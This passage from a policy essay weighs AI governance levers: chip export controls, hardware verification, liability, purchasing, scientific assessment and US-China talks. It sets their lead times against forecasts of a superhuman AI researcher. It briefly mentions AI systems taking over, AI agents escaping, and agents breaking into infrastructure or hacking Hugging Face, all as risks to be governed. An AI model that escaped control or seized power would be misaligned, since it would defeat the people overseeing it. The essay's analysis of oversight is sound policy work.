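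The rule would also be easy to undo. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS had advised that renting out computing fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill to give it the power to regulate such rentals. A data-centre company could therefore argue in court that the rule goes beyond existing law. Officials may also revise the rule after public comments close on 19 January 2027, the date given in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

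The norm against using nuclear weapons took decades to form, and no official can repeal it by signing a document. But a norm that forms slowly isn't necessarily permanent. Five European governments left the landmine ban within about a year of announcing that they would. Laws usually outlast executive rules, and some last too long. The cap on nuclear liability was supposed to be temporary but is almost seventy years old.

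Scientific assessment comes closest to being both quick and durable. Governments can set up a panel within months, and if one government leaves, the others can continue without it.

### A calendar from January 2027

Suppose that work on every lever starts in January 2027. All the entries below are inferences, and they are optimistic about politics.

| Lever | January 2028 | January 2030 | January 2032 |
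|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A revised rule, perhaps a statute | Controls that a new president has kept or dropped; Huawei still behind | Possibly Chinese chips good enough to export widely |
| Scientific assessment | A second annual UN report; joint tests of open-weight models | Agreement on many current abilities | Several years of predictions to check, but perhaps no theory of future systems |
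| Hardware checks | Location checks on new exports; inventories where hosts agree | At best, built-in checks on most compute | Built-in checks on most compute; methods fit for a treaty |
| Liability | A federal statute, if the president signs one | Settlements and early rulings | A few appeal decisions |
| Purchasing | Audit and security clauses in new contracts | Whatever clauses the new administration has kept | Routine practice, if suppliers have adopted it |
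| Taboos | Matching American and Chinese statements on nuclear launch | A decision on whether to negotiate binding rules for autonomous weapons | Perhaps a treaty without the main military powers |

The current American presidential term ends in January 2029, before the three-year mark, so export rules and purchasing clauses have to survive a change of president.

The hardware entries depend on how long chip companies need for development. Ansari cites a range of 18 months to four years, which would put the first chips with built-in checks on sale between July 2028 and January 2031. If the world's compute keeps doubling every seven months and every manufacturer takes part, the covered share would be:

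| Development time | January 2030 | January 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 83% | 98% |
| 4 years | 0% | 70% |

These figures are probably too high, because doubling every seven months would multiply the world's compute by almost 400 in five years. The estimate Ansari cites adds four years for deployment, so adequate coverage would come between mid-2032 and early 2035.

### Forecasts of AI progress as a deadline

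Forecasts of AI progress have recently changed faster than most policies can. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the group's forecasters thought this milestone was likely in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

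The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR estimated that a combined test score for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

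The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The public version of the study also omits the evidence for ruling out another explanation, a change in how fast training compute was growing.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reports that Paul Christiano, who researches AI, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

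Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts rely too much on tests with clear right answers. He finds that on real research work inside OpenAI, the length of task AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Naam and METR may both be right, since they studied different companies and different kinds of work. The work Naam studied is closer to what a superhuman researcher would have to do, but his evidence covers only a few months.

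A simple model shows how much the choice of forecast matters. Suppose a milestone has an even chance of arriving within *T* years, and that its chance of arriving in any year is the same as long as it hasn't yet arrived. A condition with a lead time of *L* years will then exist before the milestone with a probability of

2^(−*L*/*T*)

| Lead time | Even chance by end of 2027 | Even chance by end of 2029 | Even chance by end of 2046 |
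|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 79% | 97% |
| 3 years | 13% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 years | 3% | 31% | 84% |

The last column is close to the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, although they were asked about a more demanding milestone, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Only levers that work within months are likely to be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, but if the longest are right, nearly all of them could be ready and durability matters more than speed. A government that can't tell which forecast to believe should use the quick levers now and also start on the slow ones, because slow levers become useless mainly when everyone waits for certainty before starting them.

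Developers could also postpone the deadline by pausing AI development. If they paused for a year while engineers kept working on hardware checks, a lever that takes three years would be ready after only two years of AI progress. In the first column, its chance of being ready in time would double from about 13% to 25%. A condition met after the deadline would be useful too, because governments would still need to check what companies did with a superhuman AI researcher.

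### How the levers help and hinder one another

Governments can impose hardware checks most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Export controls help preserve that concentration by keeping chipmaking machines out of China, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones allow constant evasion. Carefully targeted enforcement at a manageable cost to companies works best in the model, but officials can't use the model to determine whether today's rules are already too strict.

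A separate Chinese supply chain would weaken an American mandate more than it would weaken a treaty. American law can't put checks on chips made in Chinese factories. A treaty between the two countries would have to cover those chips anyway, so the separate supply chain would mainly add factories to inspect.

Controls may also erode the trust that joint assessment and inspections need. The November rule tested this by accident, because President Trump arrived in Shenzhen three days after its announcement. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, but the Chinese account of the summit still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. That suggests new controls don't automatically end talks. But a promise to cooperate is easy to make, and Xi had a reason to stay friendly with a president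 whose own officials disagreed about the controls. The two sides' decision on whether to extend their trade truce, which has a deadline of 10 January 2027, will be better evidence.

Cooperation faces obstacles besides export controls. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety.

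Liability can also reduce the disclosure that scientific assessment relies on. Legislators would do best to protect safety reports in the same law that creates the liability. If the protection came a few years later, companies might already have learned not to write down worrying results.

Agreed evidence has fewer drawbacks. A negligence case often depends on whether the company should have foreseen the harm, and a developer would struggle to call escaping agents unforeseeable once a UN panel has published a brief on them. The same brief would weaken the defence, available in Europe, that nobody could have discovered the defect. Purchasing officials could write an agreed test into contracts instead of inventing their own. Campaigners could use the findings as the Red Cross used its expert meetings on blinding lasers.

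Government purchasing could help hardware checks. If the American government ordered chips with built-in checks for its own data centres, manufacturers would have a first customer and engineers would learn how the checks fail in ordinary use. The order would not need to be large. Ford needed only 5,000 government cars to try out its airbags.

### Restrict supply first, or build verification first

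Emery-Xu and colleagues argue for restricting supply. They find that the only multilateral approach to powerful military technologies with a strong historical precedent is to stop them from spreading and agree on norms for their use. They therefore think non-proliferation may have to be the foundation for governing AI, though they warn that it may work less well for AI than it has for nuclear weapons.

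The nuclear precedent fits this order less well than it seems to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted supply and required inspections at the same time, and suppliers sold equipment only to buyers who accepted safeguards. It also mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons. China already has frontier AI developers, so denying it chips can slow them down but can't prevent China from entering the field. Restricting supply to third countries makes more sense, and would work better if China joined in, as the Soviet Union joined the nuclear suppliers. Huawei's wish to sell chips abroad makes China's participation less likely. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider it too soon to choose between non-proliferation, verified limits and a single international monopoly on advanced AI.

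Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, would start with verification, since rivals won't accept limits they can't check. They cite Vice President JD Vance, who said he didn't know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might not pause too. They want governments to pay for verification technology now and decide later what to agree on. Ammann helped design one of the main proposals, the FlexHEG chip, so she is not a neutral judge of its feasibility.

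The history of the nuclear test ban supports Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse on preparation but not on results. Seismologists had a working network before governments signed the treaty, which still hasn't taken effect. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also point to a difficulty that better chips won't remove. Nuclear inspectors can schedule visits by calculating how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb, but nobody can calculate how long a developer would need to build AI with a dangerous ability.

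Engineers can develop verification methods without any foreign government's consent while export controls stay in force. Verification and export controls conflict mainly when the controls can't be relaxed. China would want something in return for admitting inspectors, and access to chips is the most obvious thing the United States could offer. The revised OVERWATCH bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would make the controls more dependable but prevent the United States from offering those chips. Congress could preserve that option by adding an exception for chips subject to agreed checks.

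### What a crisis could speed up

A crisis speeds up decisions, especially those that require little of governments. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion in April 1986, governments had adopted conventions on warning one another about nuclear accidents and on helping afterwards. They did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties. Less than twelve weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, senators announced a bill on hacking by AI agents, but it hasn't become law.

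Engineering is harder to speed up. If a crisis halved the shortest development time for checks built into chips, to nine months, the new chips would still take another year to make up 70% of the world's compute. A crisis could help more if it led governments to admit inspectors to existing data centres, because inspectors can start counting chips immediately. It could not quickly produce appeal court rulings or a theory of how future models will behave.

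Frightened legislators tend to use existing proposals. Congress could require double hulls the year after the *Exxon Valdez* spill partly because American officials had proposed them in the 1970s. *A theory of international technology regulation* argues that international rules tend to become more binding over time without changing much in substance, so a poor proposal adopted in a hurry could last for a long time.

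A crisis can also push policy the wrong way. If an American company's AI agents caused a disaster in the United States, Congress would probably turn to audits and liability. But if people blamed a Chinese model, Congress might tighten export controls and lose interest in mutual inspections.

The most dangerous case would be an accident that the US or China mistook for an attack by the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would reassure the other if its AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the investor Stephen Wu told the newspaper that its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments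 need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis happens. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, during which some urgent messages had taken hours to arrive.
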